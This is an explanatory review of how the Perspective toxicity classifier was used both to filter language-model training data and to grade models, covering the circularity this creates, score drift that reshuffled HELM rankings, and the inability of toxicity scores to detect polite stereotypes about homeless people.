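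It is also hard to tell how much filtering affects current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of a harm filter for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2, among others. Those models are now old, but the survey found that developers had become less open about their filters over time.

### Grading with the same classifier

The sentence-completion test that Welbl and colleagues used comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The paper took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model completes the first half, and Perspective scores the result. The test therefore uses Perspective to select the sentences, label the prompts as toxic or harmless, and grade the models.

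Three of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-2's outputs by hand, and their judgements agreed with Perspective's scores 80% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the scores track obvious abuse, but the sample is too small to show how Perspective scores something as specific as a polite stereotype about homeless people.

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. They trained GPT-2 further on the 5% of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores. On a set of especially difficult prompts, the share of outputs graded as toxic fell from 38.9% to 11.2%. The model probably did become less abusive, as in the DeepMind experiment by Welbl and colleagues. But without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from less abuse and how much from the model learning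 to write text that gets low Perspective scores.

An invented example shows why it matters that the same classifier filters the training data and grades the model. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered text writes 100 crude insults and 100 polite stereotypes during a test. The developer's filter catches 80% of the insults in the training text and 25% of the stereotypes, roughly what Perspective caught in the 2024 audit's crude and polite datasets. If the model's output falls in proportion, the retrained model writes 20 insults and 75 stereotypes.

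A different classifier with the same detection rates but unrelated errors would flag about 35 of those 95 harmful texts. The original classifier might flag almost none, because the model learned to write them from text that this classifier had failed to flag. A developer using the original classifier would then see measured toxicity fall to nearly zero, although the number of harmful texts had only halved.

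Real models don't copy their training text so neatly. Even the most strictly filtered model in the DeepMind study wrote something that Perspective scored as toxic for 17% of harmless prompts. But after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with Perspective when it scored an output as toxic, so the scores could also make a model look worse than it was.

Welbl and colleagues knew about the problem. They filtered the training text with Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation", but used a separate classifier to screen the models' outputs. That classifier was trained on Civil Comments, where raters had not marked many comments hostile to the poor as toxic. It may therefore miss the same kinds of comments as Perspective, in which case it isn't an independent check.

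Hartmann and colleagues argue that the loop amplifies Perspective's errors. They acknowledge that their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search, and they didn't measure the effect. The individual steps are well supported, but no study in the review traces a particular stereotype from training text to a model's grade.

### Scores that changed without notice

The grader also changed over time. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. Its creators had scored it before September 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.

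The newer scores may well be more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct its weaknesses, but comparing them with older scores can mislead researchers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from a detoxification method published only months earlier, the average worst score per prompt fell from 0.332 to 0.236. A rival method with a fresh score of 0.236 would have looked much better than the published result, even though the two methods performed equally well on this measure.

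The team also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. The toxicity results of 13 models changed, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old ranking was still useful for telling the best models from the worst, but not for comparing models in the middle.

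### What a low score shows about a chatbot

A chatbot that does well on RealToxicityPrompts rarely completes sentences taken from the web with text that Perspective scores as rude. That matters to a company that doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers.

The test by Gehman and colleagues provides very weak evidence about stereotypes of homeless people. Most of the harmful generalisations in OATH-Frames scored below 0.5, the test's threshold for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues chose their prompts by toxicity score, not by topic, so the prompts weren't chosen to elicit text about homelessness. The completions are at most 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves little room for advice or an argument.

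Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether to rent a flat to someone leaving a shelter, and the chatbot warmly recommends a larger deposit because "people who have been homeless often struggle to look after a home". The answer contains nothing rude, but it could keep the applicant from getting the flat.

A low toxicity score isn't evidence that a chatbot gives such answers, either. Welbl and colleagues explicitly left stereotypes out of their study because the definition of toxicity doesn't cover them. To find out how a model answers, researchers have to ask it about homeless people and judge the content of its responses, as Gueorguieva and Caliskan did with their yes-or-no questions about stigmatised groups.

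### Was Perspective worse than its rivals?

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because Jigsaw was unusually open. It published model documentation, training data and its own bias tests, and let researchers query the service for free. Hartmann and colleagues warn that no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors, so the many criticisms of Perspective don't show that it was worse.

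Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In the 2024 audit of five services, Perspective missed the most attacks in the dataset of polite hate, but it had the lowest false positive rate on two of the four datasets. A low false positive rate is an advantage when filtering training data, because false positives delete harmless text about minorities.

Switching to another classifier won't necessarily break the loop. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and missed the hostility to poor people that the raters had overlooked. The model behind the "latest" version of OpenAI's moderation service can change, so researchers who use it could have the same trouble comparing results over time.

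### The scores that will remain

Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and released them with the date of each query. The archive includes the toxicity and identity attack scores but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

It includes nearly all of Civil Comments, so researchers will still be able to study how Perspective scored thousands of comments about poor people. OATH-Frames isn't on the list. Unless someone scores its posts before the service closes, researchers will need Ranjit and colleagues' own records to work out the miss rate that the team didn't report.
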